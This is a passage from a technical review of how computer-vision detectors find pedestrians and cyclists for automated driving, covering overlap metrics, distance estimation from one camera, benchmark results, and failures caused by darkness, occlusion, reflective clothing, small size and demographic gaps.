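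*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) goes further and argues that, under certain assumptions about the planner, IoU has no direct correlation with safety. It suggests calling a detection safe if the predicted box completely contains the labelled one. Adding a margin to every predicted box makes this more likely. With 4 extra pixels on each side, the distant pedestrian's box measures 42 by 18 pixels. It contains the whole person, but its IoU is 0.45, so the standard test counts it as a miss. A usable test also has to limit how much empty road a box covers, because a box around the entire image would contain everyone in it.

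Overlap also doesn't depend on where the car is. A box one metre too close and a box one metre too far away have the same IoU, but the second leads the planner to brake later. *EC-IoU* (2024) therefore adjusts the overlap score for the object's position relative to the car. *USC* (2022) replaces the score with spatial constraints that a set of detections either meets or violates, and shows cases where IoU and two of its variants give the wrong answer by that standard.

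*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) provides the better evidence for such a measure. It compared the USC metric with the collision rate in a simulation where the car acted on the detections. A different planner might tolerate different errors, so the comparison would need to be repeated for each system.

IoU is still useful because it doesn't depend on the planner, so researchers can use it to compare detectors. It also rewards tight boxes, which help show whether someone is on the kerb or in the lane. A very low IoU threshold would also let a box match the wrong person in a group. But for a distant pedestrian, a miss at a threshold of 0.5 can mean that the detector drew no box or that its box was only a few pixels off. Reporting recall at several thresholds, along with the position error in metres, would separate these cases.

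### How accuracy falls with size

In Braun and colleagues' 2018 tests, the best detector had a log-average miss rate of 7.3% on mostly visible people more than 40 pixels tall and 16.6% on those between 30 and 60 pixels. The two groups overlap, so the gap between near and distant people was probably larger. Braun and colleagues did not score detections of people under 20 pixels tall. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, this cutoff would exclude a 1.7-metre adult beyond 85 metres and a 1.2-metre child beyond 60 metres.

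Pedestrian sizes varied less in earlier benchmarks. According to *CityPersons* (2017), more than 70% of the pedestrians in Caltech, then a leading dataset, were between 50 and 100 pixels tall.

Detectors have improved a great deal since, but they are still less accurate for pedestrians who appear small in the image. MQCODet's mean average precision is 60.4% for large pedestrians, 35.2% for medium ones and 24.1% for small ones. Some of this gap arises because the figures average over overlap thresholds up to 0.95, which are harder to meet with small boxes. MQCODet also improved least on its baseline for small pedestrians, by 2.3 percentage points compared with 4.4 for medium ones.

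*DensePed-Lite* (2026), a detector small enough for cheap hardware, has a recall of 52.9% and a precision of 79.7% on CityPersons, a dataset of street images taken from a car. It misses nearly half the people, whereas Feifel and colleagues' best design had a log-average miss rate of about 9% on the same dataset. The two measures are not directly comparable, and Feifel and colleagues' larger network accounts for some of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from the small and hidden people whom the "reasonable" subset leaves out.

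A safety calculation needs the chance of detection at each distance, and three size groups are too coarse to provide it. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) measured recall as a continuous curve against the area of a person's box in the image. The system watches crossings through fisheye cameras on traffic-signal poles. Because a fisheye lens does not follow the pinhole relation, the simulation projected each person through a model of the lens to find the box area, read the chance of detection off the curve, and counted the person as missed with the remaining probability.

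A second camera at the opposite edge of the crossing raised the calculated share of people detected by 10 to 13 percentage points, assuming the two cameras' misses are independent. The gain will be smaller if some people are hard to detect from both sides, for example because of dark clothing.

### Distance from a single camera

The planner needs to know where on the road a person is, and a box in an image gives only the direction. Turning the pinhole relation around gives the distance:

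distance = focal length in pixels × real height / height in pixels

The camera measures a person's height in pixels but not their real height, so a short person nearby and a tall person further away can produce the same box.

Bertoni, Kreiss and Alahi (2019), in *MonoLoco*, calculated how much this ambiguity costs. Suppose a system assumes that everyone has the average height h_mean. For a person of height h at distance d, the estimate will be d × h_mean/h, so the error is

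e = d × |1 − h_mean/h|

They call the distance error that comes from not knowing a person's height the task error. European men average 178 cm and women 165 cm, each with a standard deviation of about 7 cm, and a detector is not given the person's sex. For adults, these figures give a quite small average error of about 4.6% of the distance, or 0.9 metres at 20 metres and 2.3 metres at 50.

Assuming an adult's height causes a larger error for children. A child 1.2 metres tall at 20 metres appears 60 pixels tall with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If the system assumes a 1.7-metre adult, it places the child at 20 × 1.7/1.2, or about 28 metres. Suppose a car at 50 km/h brakes when the estimated distance reaches its stopping distance of 19 metres. The child is then 13.4 metres away, and the car hits them at about 34 km/h. Bertoni and colleagues extended their calculation to people as young as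 14, who add 6% to 8% to the variation in height, but not to small children.

Their own method uses more than a person's total height. A separate network first locates joints such as the shoulders, hips and ankles in the image. A small network with about 400,000 parameters then converts the joint positions into a distance μ and a spread b. It trains on the loss

L = |1 − μ/x| / b + ln(2b)

where x is the true distance. The fraction |1 − μ/x| is the relative error. A large b reduces the first term but increases the second, so claiming high uncertainty everywhere does not pay. If the network estimates 22 metres for a person at 20, the relative error is 0.10. The loss is then −0.61 with b = 0.10, −0.30 with b = 0.05 and −0.18 with b = 0.30. It is lowest when b equals the size of the error, so the network learns to predict how wrong it is likely to be, without anyone labelling the uncertainty.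 Detectors can learn a variance for each edge of a box in a similar way.

The loss comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal distribution. Using the relative error makes a one-metre mistake count for more when the person is close.

Bertoni and colleagues tested the method on KITTI, partly with a network trained only on nuScenes. The table gives the average distance error in metres for pedestrians detected by all the methods, for each of KITTI's three difficulty levels.

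| Method | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mono3D, an earlier single-camera detector | 2.13 | 2.85 | 3.68 |
| MonoLoco, trained on KITTI | 0.94 | 1.09 | 1.27 |
| MonoLoco, trained on nuScenes | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| 3DOP, with two cameras | 0.63 | 1.18 | 1.94 |
| Task error | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The best version's average error was within about half a metre of the task error, but error rose sharply with distance. On nuScenes, with the weaker of two joint detectors, the average error was 0.74 metres for people within 10 metres and 4.12 metres for those beyond 30. At long range the joints were only a few pixels apart, so small mistakes in locating them added to the uncertainty from not knowing each person's height.

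The predicted intervals, μ plus or minus the spread, contained the true distance for 68% of the pedestrians in the KITTI validation images. An exact Laplace model would give 63%, so the intervals were slightly too wide. The team then added an estimate of epistemic uncertainty by running the network 50 times with a random fifth of its units switched off, which raised the share to 84%.

Overestimating a pedestrian's distance is worse for a driver than underestimating it. The method placed 48% of the 1,932 matched pedestrians further away than they were. For 89% of these, the true distance lay inside the interval, so a planner that used the near end of the interval would not have overestimated the distance. The remaining 11%, about 100 people, were closer than the near end. Bertoni and colleagues did not report how many of them were children. A child's body has different proportions from an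 adult's, which might help a network that uses joints to estimate distance, but only if it has trained on enough children.

### Feet, successive frames and a second camera

The point where a person's feet touch the ground can be used to estimate their distance without knowing their height. On a flat road, with the camera 1.4 metres up and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the child's feet at 20 metres appear 70 pixels below the horizon and the adult's feet at 28 metres appear 50 pixels below it, which is enough of a difference to tell them apart.

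The method is more sensitive to small errors at longer distances. At 50 metres the feet are 28 pixels below the horizon, and an error of one pixel shifts the estimate by nearly 2 metres. If the car's nose dips by half a degree under braking, the horizon moves by 9 pixels. If the system does not correct for this, the estimate for someone at 50 metres could be anywhere from 38 to 73 metres, depending on the direction of the error. Slopes have a similar effect, and parked cars often hide people's feet.

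Successive frames help in another way. As the car approaches, a person's box grows, and the rate of growth gives the time to collision without any assumption about height:

time to collision = height in pixels / growth in pixels per second

A system that mistakes a child for an adult overestimates the distance and the closing speed by the same factor, so the ratio between them is still correct. If the system also measures how far the car has travelled, it can calculate the actual distance to the person, as long as the person is not moving toward or away from the car.

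Box growth is also harder to measure at a distance. At 50 km/h and 20 frames a second, the box of the child at 20 metres grows by about 2 pixels per frame. The box of an adult at 50 metres grows by half a pixel, which is less than the usual error in its edges. Over half a second, the adult's box grows by about 5 pixels, enough for a rough estimate, but the car has travelled 7 metres by then.

A stereo system measures distance directly by comparing where the same point appears in two side-by-side cameras. The horizontal difference, or disparity, is the focal length in pixels times the distance between the cameras, divided by the distance to the point. With cameras half a metre apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the disparity is 25 pixels at 20 metres, 18 at 28 metres and 10 at 50. A one-pixel error in disparity causes a distance error of about 0.8 metres at 20 metres and 5 metres at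 50. At long range, stereo is less precise than guessing an adult's height, which fits 3DOP's results on the harder pedestrians. But stereo is much safer for a child at 20 metres, where a wrong guess about height causes an error of 8 metres.

### Current results for pedestrians and cyclists

Researchers now usually train one network to predict a full three-dimensional box. They test it on KITTI using average precision, with a three-dimensional IoU threshold of 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. The table gives average precision in percent on the test set at moderate difficulty.

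| Detector | Year | Cameras | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDGP | 2025 | One | 9.89 | 2.82 |
| MonoDLGD | 2025 | One | 10.44 | 4.39 |
| MonoLaDN | 2026 | One | 10.81 | 4.45 |
| MonoMIP | 2026 | One | 12.41 | 6.01 |
| StereoDETR | 2025 | Two | 23.25 | 24.29 |

The two-camera result comes from *StereoDETR* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which also shows that distance is the main weakness of the single-camera detectors. Replacing MonoDGP's predicted distance for each car with the true one, and leaving its other predictions alone, raised its average precision on cars in the validation set from 22.5% to 52.8%. On the pedestrian test, MonoDGP could often find people without placing them accurately, scoring 49.0% for boxes in the image and 9.9% for boxes in three dimensions.

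The low figures partly reflect how strict the test is. The formula for a sideways shift also applies to an error in distance, with the depth of the box in place of its width. If a pedestrian's box is 0.8 metres deep, a distance error of 0.27 metres is enough for the detection to fail, even if everything else is perfect. By the calculation above, the average error from unknown height alone is larger than this beyond about 6 metres. For a cyclist riding directly away from the camera, whose box is about 1.8 metres deep, the allowed error is 0.6 metres. For a car 4 metres long it is 0.7 metres, even at the car's stricter limit. An average precision of 12% therefore means that the planner cannot rely on the predicted position to within a few tens of centimetres, not that the detector misses 88% of pedestrians.

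The single-camera detectors do worse on cyclists than on pedestrians, although cyclists have longer boxes. Mu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of cyclists in the training data. A single-camera network has to learn from examples how large cyclists are and how they look at each distance, whereas a stereo network can compare the two images. StereoDETR does slightly better on cyclists than on pedestrians. It predicts distance on a grid at a quarter of the image's resolution, compared with a sixteenth in earlier designs. A person 10 pixels wide spans two or three cells of the finer grid and less than one cell of the coarser grid.

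Single-camera methods have become more accurate by making better use of geometry. *MonoMIP* (2026) projects image features onto several horizontal planes at different heights above the road. This extends the ground-contact calculation to the parts of a person above the feet. It has the best single-camera results in the table and processes an image in 27.9 milliseconds.

*MonoLaDN* (Vu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, a network that processes both images and text, only during training. The model writes short explanations of each object's distance, size, direction and how much of it is hidden. The detector learns to reconstruct these explanations from versions with added noise. The finished detector runs without the language model, so it is as fast as MonoDGP. Vu and colleagues found that, during training, its distance estimates drew mainly on the area where the object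 meets the ground and the scene around it.

*Difficulty-Aware Label-Guided Denoising for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025), which introduced MonoDLGD, reports smaller gains for pedestrians than for cyclists. MonoDLGD models uncertainty in an object's horizontal extent, and pedestrians are narrow.

Geometric corrections to distance estimates help most at short range. *Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2026) corrects for the gap between an object's visible front surface and its labelled centre. On the Waymo dataset, this raised average precision by 4.8 percentage points within 30 metres and by 1.6 points between 30 and 50 metres. Beyond 50 metres, the distance estimates were too noisy for the correction to help much.

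Vu and colleagues measured that noise for cars. On KITTI, their detector's average distance error was 0.32 metres within 20 metres and 1.54 metres beyond 40. On nuScenes, which has different cameras and cities, the same detector without further training had errors of 0.55 and 4.76 metres. Distance estimates for pedestrians and cyclists seem likely to worsen at least as much from such a change, but Vu and colleagues tested only cars.

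In *Adaptive Dual Uncertainty Optimization*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) added 13 kinds of artificial noise, blur, weather and other damage to KITTI images, each at its highest severity. The average precision of MonoFlex, a single-camera detector from 2021, fell to 0.88% on pedestrians and 0.83% on cyclists, even with a lenient overlap limit of 0.25. It scored zero for both on six of the 13 kinds. When the network adjusted itself to the damaged images as it processed them, the averages rose to 7.19% and 5.10%. A car using this method would no longer have exactly the detector that its engineers tested.

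MonoFlex makes several distance estimates for each object, each with its own uncertainty, and gives more weight to those with lower uncertainty. The uncertainties rose as the images got worse, as a planner would need. But when Hu and colleagues trained the network to reduce the uncertainties directly, one estimator's uncertainty quickly fell close to zero, and its estimate outweighed the rest. The stated uncertainty fell, but the system lost the benefit of combining several estimates.

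## How posture, clothing, occlusion and rarity affect detection

A detector can find one pedestrian and miss another who fills as many pixels. The cause may be posture, occlusion, lighting, clothing, or a shortage of similar people in the training images. These causes overlap on real streets, so most of the evidence comes from tests that vary one of them or group people by one of them afterwards.

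### Posture, viewing angle and carried objects

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in EuroCity Persons images, all more than 60 pixels tall. Five of the detectors were pedestrian specialists from 2019 to 2022, and three were versions of YOLOv12, a general detector from 2025. The team used existing annotations of 17 joints on each person to calculate whether the legs were together or apart and whether an elbow was bent by at least 90°, and took the direction each person faced from the labels. At a score threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of the people on average.

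| Harder to detect | Easier to detect | Gap in miss rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Legs together | Legs apart or knee bent | 6.8 |
| Both elbows straight | An elbow bent | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 |

Someone with their legs together is usually standing still, perhaps at a kerb, and someone seen from the side is often crossing the road. Size in the image does not explain the gaps in detection, because when the team repeated the test with people more than 110 pixels tall, every gap stayed in the same direction and the averages changed by less than 1.5 points.

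Rarity does not explain all of them either, because straight elbows were three times as common as bent ones. A simpler explanation, which the study did not test, is that standing still, letting the arms hang and turning sideways all make a person's outline narrower. A narrow outline gives the network less to recognise, and the same sideways error in the predicted box reduces its overlap with the true box more.

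The gaps also depend on the detector. Cascade R-CNN missed only 5.6% of people at the same threshold, and none of its posture gaps exceeded 2.5 points. At a threshold of 0.75, further training the small version of YOLOv12 on CityPersons cut the gap between standing and walking people from 12.6 to 6.8 points but widened the gap between side and back views from 7.7 to 11.5.

The detector drew boxes around many of the people it missed, but gave those boxes low scores. Before the extra training, the small YOLOv12 missed 62% of people at a score threshold of 0.75 and 6% with no threshold. A planner that used low-scoring boxes could recover many of these people, but it would also receive a great many false boxes.

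People often bend an elbow to hold a phone, carry a bag or push a cart, so carrying something did not make pedestrians harder to detect on average. But it can still distort the bounding box. *MicroVision* (Rasch and Pai, 2026), a study of street images from Gothenburg, found that two current detectors sometimes included a suitcase in the box of the person pulling it. If the suitcase more than doubles the width of the box, the overlap with the person's label falls below 0.5 and the detection counts as a miss.

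### Hidden bodies and crowds

Occlusion means that something hides part of a person. A typical case is a pedestrian behind a parked car, with only the head and chest showing. Khoshkdahan's team compared miss rates when each joint was hidden and when it was visible, again at a threshold of 0.25. The miss rate was on average 21.1 percentage points higher when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, 12.2 points higher for wrists, elbows and shoulders, and 4.7 points higher for eyes, ears and nose.

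These figures do not isolate the effect of a single joint, because a car that hides the ankles often hides the knees too. A person's own body can also hide a joint. People facing away have hidden eyes but were the easiest to detect, so the figure for the head is probably too low.

Part of the effect may come from how annotators draw boxes. Boxes in COCO, the general image collection on which YOLOv12 was trained, cover only the visible part of a person, while boxes in EuroCity Persons cover the estimated full body. If a car hides the lower 55% of a pedestrian, a box drawn exactly around the visible part has an intersection over union of 0.45 with the full-body label, so the person counts as missed. After the small YOLOv12 was trained on CityPersons, which also uses full-body boxes, its gap for a hidden left ankle fell from 32.7 to 20.9 points.

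Whether the box covers the whole body or only the visible part also affects the distance estimate. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is 1.4 metres above a flat road, and a 1.7-metre adult is 20 metres away with their lower half hidden behind a car. A box around the whole body would end 70 pixels below the horizon, while a box around the visible half ends 27.5 pixels below it. If the system treats the bottom of the smaller box as the person's feet, it places them 51 metres away.

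In a crowd, the step that removes duplicate boxes can delete a real person's box, as Braun and colleagues found with Faster R-CNN. If this step, non-maximum suppression, deletes any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one by more than 0.5, it will delete one of two equal-sized people side by side when their boxes are offset by less than a third of their width, or about 17 centimetres for adults half a metre wide. If one adult is at 20 metres and another is directly behind at 22 metres, their full-body boxes overlap by 0.83, and only one is kept. A 1.2-metre child standing directly in front of an adult has an overlap of 0.49, just under the threshold, so both boxes are kept.

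Failing to detect a person behind another often makes no difference at first, because the car has to brake for the one in front anyway. It becomes dangerous when the two separate, because the tracker has no history for the person who appears. Raising the overlap limit above which detections are discarded as duplicates keeps more people who are close together in the image, but also leaves more duplicates.

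RF-DETR, a detection transformer that does not need non-maximum suppression, did better than YOLO11 on partly visible objects in Rasch and Pai's tests. It also has more than twice as many parameters (135 million against 57 million), so its size may explain the difference.

### Darkness, weather and image noise

About 77% of US pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night, according to *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) by AAA, an American motoring organisation. AAA drove four production cars at 40 km/h toward an adult dummy crossing the road at walking pace. At night the cars used low beams on a road without street lighting. In the same test in 2019, earlier versions of these models neither warned nor braked in any of 16 night runs. The newer cars, from model years 2024 and 2025, avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 night runs.

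| Car | Avoided by day | Avoided at night | First warning by day | First warning at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 17–18 m | 7–11 m, none in two runs |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 20–23 m | 21–24 m |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 17–20 m | 9–15 m, none in one run |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 24–27 m | 24–28 m |

Such systems often combine cameras and radar, while the Tesla uses cameras alone. Stopping from 40 km/h takes about 13 metres with a half-second delay and hard braking, so all the Accord's night warnings, and most of the Malibu's, came too late to leave a comfortable margin. In its two daytime collisions, the Tesla detected the dummy and warned the driver when it was more than 20 metres away, but the car never applied its emergency brakes and slowed only because the driver lifted off the accelerator.

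Crash records for older cars show the same weakness at night. Pedestrian braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, but their effect on dark roads is negligible, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

In the dark, less light reaches each pixel, so random noise is larger relative to the signal. The camera can lengthen its exposure, but then moving objects blur. With an exposure of a thirtieth of a second and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the image of someone walking across the road 20 metres away moves by more than 2 pixels, and a swinging leg moves further.

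Hu and colleagues artificially damaged KITTI images in 13 ways, and their results give some idea of which effects matter most. Without adjustment, their single-camera detector found almost nothing on these images. The table shows its average precision in percent for three-dimensional boxes after it had adjusted itself to the damage, for nine of the 13 kinds.

| Damage, at the highest severity | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
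|---|---|---|
| Noise (average of three kinds) | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Out-of-focus blur | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Motion blur | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Pixelation | 7.3 | 2.1 |
| Snow | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Fog | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| Excess brightness | 14.0 | 15.9 |

Artificial fog and brightness mostly change contrast and colour across the whole image, and the network can compensate for much of that. Strong noise and blur destroy detail. Hu's team found that adjusting the network simply to make it more certain of its classifications raised scores that were already high but barely changed low ones, so the faintest objects stayed below the detection threshold. The team's own method gives uncertain objects more weight.

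None of the 13 kinds reproduces glare from a low sun. Glare pushes pixels to their maximum value, and where a person and the background are both at the maximum, later processing cannot separate them. The best public evidence on glare still comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's cameras.

Hu's team also tested detectors on real changes of light and weather in nuScenes. A detector trained on daytime images had an average precision of 1.5% at night, and the same design trained on night images reached only 2.8% by day. For a second design, the figures were 7.0% and 1.1%. Both darkness and the mismatch between training and use therefore contribute to the low scores. The night-trained versions probably also did worse because they had fewer training images. The first design scored 6.9% when trained on sunny images and tested on rainy ones, and 10.9% when trained on rainy images and tested on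 sunny ones.

### Reflective clothing

Retroreflective material sends light back toward its source, so it looks bright to a driver whose headlights hit it, but it does not always help automatic braking systems. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, the study behind the IIHS report, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h toward an adult dummy crossing the road. They varied the dummy's clothing and lit the crosswalk to 0, 10 or 20 lux, the last being the level US federal guidance recommends. The Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 combine a camera with radar, while the Subaru Forester uses a pair of cameras.

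The table gives the average reduction in speed before the car reached the dummy, using low beams.

| Car and crosswalk lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips on limbs | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
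| CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of all runs and the CX-5 in 88%. The Forester hit it once, when the dummy wore reflective strips under 10 lux, after slowing by more than 80%.

The strips were on the arms, legs and joints, much as on a road worker's uniform. Human drivers quickly recognise a person from the way such strips move. Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed for them under any lighting. Kidd and Spivey could not tell whether the sensors were inadequate or the detection software could not handle variation in how people look at night. The strips may have caused the failures by breaking the outline of a dark body into pieces unlike anything common in the training images. The Forester's result shows that cameras can handle the strips, but one model is not enough evidence to credit its two-camera design.

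More light did not always help. Both the CR-V and the CX-5 slowed less for a dummy in white clothes at 20 lux than at 10 lux. High beams helped more reliably. With the dummy in black on an unlit road, they raised the speed reduction from 0% to 40% in the CR-V and from 30% to 68% in the CX-5.

AAA dressed its dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective bands, which meet the highest US standard for road workers. These clothes did not worsen the results by day. At night, the number of collisions avoided in five runs rose from 1 to 3 for the Malibu and from 4 to 5 for the Tesla, stayed at 5 for the Camry, and fell from 2 to 0 for the Accord. The Accord gave no warnings in these five runs, compared with three when the dummy wore ordinary clothes. Chance alone would produce a difference in warnings that large about one time in six. Chance is a less likely explanation because the CR-V,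 also a recent Honda, failed to slow for a reflective jacket.

The four cars' totals were 12 of 20 with ordinary clothes and 13 of 20 with high-visibility clothes. An average over several models would not have shown that the Accord failed completely.

### What makes cyclists different

In *Detecting Intentions of Vulnerable Road Users Based on Collective Intelligence*, Bieshaar, Reitberger and colleagues (2018) noted that far less research had gone into detecting cyclists than pedestrians, and that cyclists were harder to detect because their appearance varies more. A cyclist is about 1.7 metres tall and 0.6 metres wide from behind, but about 1.8 metres wide from the side. As the rider turns into a side road, the bounding box changes from roughly a third as wide as it is tall to slightly wider than tall.

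A bicycle is mostly gaps, so the background shows through its wheels and frame, and the same bicycle looks different against a hedge than against a white van. A tyre or frame tube is perhaps 3.5 centimetres thick. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it spans less than 2 pixels at 20 metres and 0.7 pixels at 50 metres. If the detector first shrinks the image to a third of its width, the tube is narrower than a pixel even at 20 metres.

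The results for damaged images fit this explanation. Noise, poor focus and pixelation, which remove fine detail, left much lower scores for cyclists than for pedestrians, while fog and brightness affected both about equally. But strong colour saturation also left cyclists with a much lower average precision than pedestrians (2.9% against 11.3%), which a bicycle's thin tubes do not explain.

A person walking a bicycle has features of both pedestrians and cyclists. Rasch and Pai label the person as a pedestrian and the bicycle as a separate object. YOLO11 detected such pedestrians correctly but sometimes drew an extra cyclist box over them. Non-maximum suppression usually runs separately for each class, so it keeps both boxes. The planner then has to treat the person either as a pedestrian, who is likely to continue at walking pace, or as a cyclist, who may soon be moving at 18 km/h. The woman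 killed in Tempe was pushing a bicycle, and there too reclassification changed her predicted path.

Cyclists are also rare in many training sets. KITTI's training images contain 28,742 labelled cars, 4,487 pedestrians and 1,627 cyclists. Suppose an image patch is so unclear that pedestrians and cyclists look the same in it. A network trained to minimise its average error learns to score such patches by how common each class is, here 0.73 for "pedestrian" and 0.27 for "cyclist". With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies all of them as pedestrians.

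Many detectors reduce the effect of such imbalances by changing the training loss. The focal loss for one example is

loss = −(1 − p)^γ × ln(p)

where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer and γ is usually 2. The first factor shrinks the contribution of examples the network already gets right. With the ordinary logarithmic loss, a cyclist scored at 0.3 counts about 11 times as much as a car scored at 0.9. With the focal loss, the ratio is about 560. This makes better use of the cyclists in the data, but it cannot teach the network what a cyclist looks like from an angle or in a light that the data do not contain.

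### E-scooters and parked bicycles

Cyclists are less rare in MicroVision, a dataset of 8,706 images with 34,866 labelled objects. Rasch and Pai filmed with a GoPro camera for a year while cycling, riding an e-scooter or walking, and selected frames to balance the classes. Most of the images come from daytime and fair weather, and the camera was often on a pavement or cycle path, so results from the dataset do not carry over directly to cars.

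The table gives the average precision of RF-DETR, the best of the three detectors they trained, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Class | Labelled objects | All sizes | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 17,032 | 62.9% | 43.8% | 86.9% |
| Cyclist | 4,772 | 81.3% | 33.2% | 93.2% |
| E-scooter rider | 5,091 | 88.9% | 49.9% | 95.0% |
| Parked bicycle | 4,289 | 59.7% | 23.3% | 81.8% |
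| Parked e-scooter | 3,682 | 70.2% | 22.6% | 87.9% |

Cyclists scored higher than pedestrians overall, although the dataset has less than a third as many of them. This is partly because many of the pedestrians were small figures in the background. Among small objects, pedestrians scored higher, possibly because a bicycle is hard to detect from so few pixels. Large cyclists may be easier to detect than large pedestrians because they have a more distinctive shape.

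"Small" here means a bounding box that covers fewer than 9,216 pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult pedestrian is small beyond about 10 metres and a cyclist seen from the side beyond about 18. A car at 50 km/h needs 19 metres to stop, and both are small at that distance, so the "small" column is the relevant one.

E-scooter riders had the best results at every size, even though they can look like pedestrians from a distance. They usually stand upright and close to the handlebar, so their outline may vary less than a cyclist's. Telling them apart from pedestrians matters because e-scooters travel about as fast as bicycles. Parked bicycles had the lowest score overall, and among small objects both kinds of parked vehicle scored lower than any of the people. Rasch and Pai attribute this largely to dense parking, where the vehicles hide one another.

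### Children, people with mobility aids, and skin tone

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images. They added 20,115 age labels and 16,070 gender labels to the images, and used 3,513 existing skin-tone labels from the BDD100K dataset. They included only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion.

The detectors missed children more often than adults, by an average of 20.1 percentage points. The gap between women and men was 1.2 points overall, but at night the detectors missed significantly more women. The gap between people with darker and lighter skin was 0.4 points.

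Size probably explains some of the gap for children. The 50-pixel minimum removes the smallest people of all ages, but the remaining children still appear smaller than adults at the same distance. Comparing children and adults of equal height in the image would show how much of the gap remains after accounting for size. Comparing them at equal distance is more relevant for a driving system, because the car needs the same distance to stop for both.

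A smaller study, *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022), seems to contradict this result. Sharma, Hade and Tian collected 2,000 pictures from the web with 5,932 labelled people, and trained five detectors to find people and sort them into four groups. The table shows the average precision of YOLOX, one of the best of the five, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

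| Group | Labelled people | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Children up to 16 | 1,646 | 56.4% |
| People who looked 50 or older | 815 | 52.4% |
| People with a wheelchair, walker, mobility scooter, crutches or cane | 942 | 68.0% |
| Everyone else | 2,529 | 47.8% |

In this study, children scored higher than the adults in the last group. But more than a quarter of the labelled people were children, a far larger share than in ordinary street scenes, and Sharma and colleagues left out background figures too small to classify. Their scores also combine detection with classification, so a detector that found an older woman but put her in the last group got no credit for finding her. The two studies are compatible if detectors miss children mainly because children are small and rare, but neither study tested this explanation.

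The high score for people with mobility aids is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the test set had only 196 images and probably showed fewer than 100 people with an aid. A wheelchair's regular, distinctive shape may help a network that has seen hundreds of wheelchairs. People with mobility aids are far rarer in ordinary driving datasets, and nuScenes leaves them out of its detection score. Zhang and colleagues say that a wheelchair's low profile causes missed detections and confusion with small vehicles, but they give no measurement of the effect. Researchers can measure it with *PMMA* (2026), which has more than 28,000 labelled images and nine categories of pedestrians with mobility aids.

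Results on skin tone differ. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern that found precision 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people in low light. Li and colleagues point out that this study used one dataset and two general detectors, but their own sample is too small to rule out a gap of that size. If the 3,513 people were split evenly by skin tone and the miss rate was 20%, chance alone could shift the measured gap by about 2.6 points either way, and an uneven split would widen that margin. The two studies also use different measures, so their results may not conflict.

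### How far annotators agree

All these results assume that the annotators' labels are correct. To check their own labels, Rasch and Pai had three people independently label the same 258 images. They measured agreement on class with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Objects | Agreement on class | Average overlap of matched boxes |
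|---|---|---|
| Small pedestrians | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Large pedestrians | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Small cyclists | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Large cyclists | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Small parked bicycles | 0.68 | 0.87 |

The overlap figures include only pairs of boxes that overlapped by more than 0.5, so they leave out the worst disagreements. An average overlap of 0.86 for small pedestrians means that many pairs of human boxes would not count as matches at the strictest thresholds, 0.90 and 0.95. Even an excellent detector could not score 100% on such labels. It may also make some of the same errors as the annotators, because the annotators of this dataset started from boxes drawn by a YOLO model and corrected them.

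Class labels depend on annotation rules as well as appearance. Rasch and Pai count a rider waiting at a traffic light, or just getting on, as a cyclist. When a rider gets off to push, one labelled object becomes two, with no obvious frame for the change. Large delivery cycles and mopeds are excluded because these were rare. In a crowded bicycle rack, the rules cover only the closest and clearest bicycle, so a detector that finds the others is penalised for false detections. Age is also hard to label. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low scores for older people partly to the difficulty of judging who looks 50.

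Label errors limit how well a test can check a detector's uncertainty estimates. Suppose a detector places the edge of a pedestrian's box with a true standard deviation of 1 pixel and reports exactly that. If the annotators' edges scatter around the real one with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, the measured differences have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 pixels. The detector then appears to understate its uncertainty by more than half, although its estimate is correct. Adjusting the estimate to match the labels would add the annotators' error to the detector's reported uncertainty.

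## Confidence scores: calibration by class and by box size

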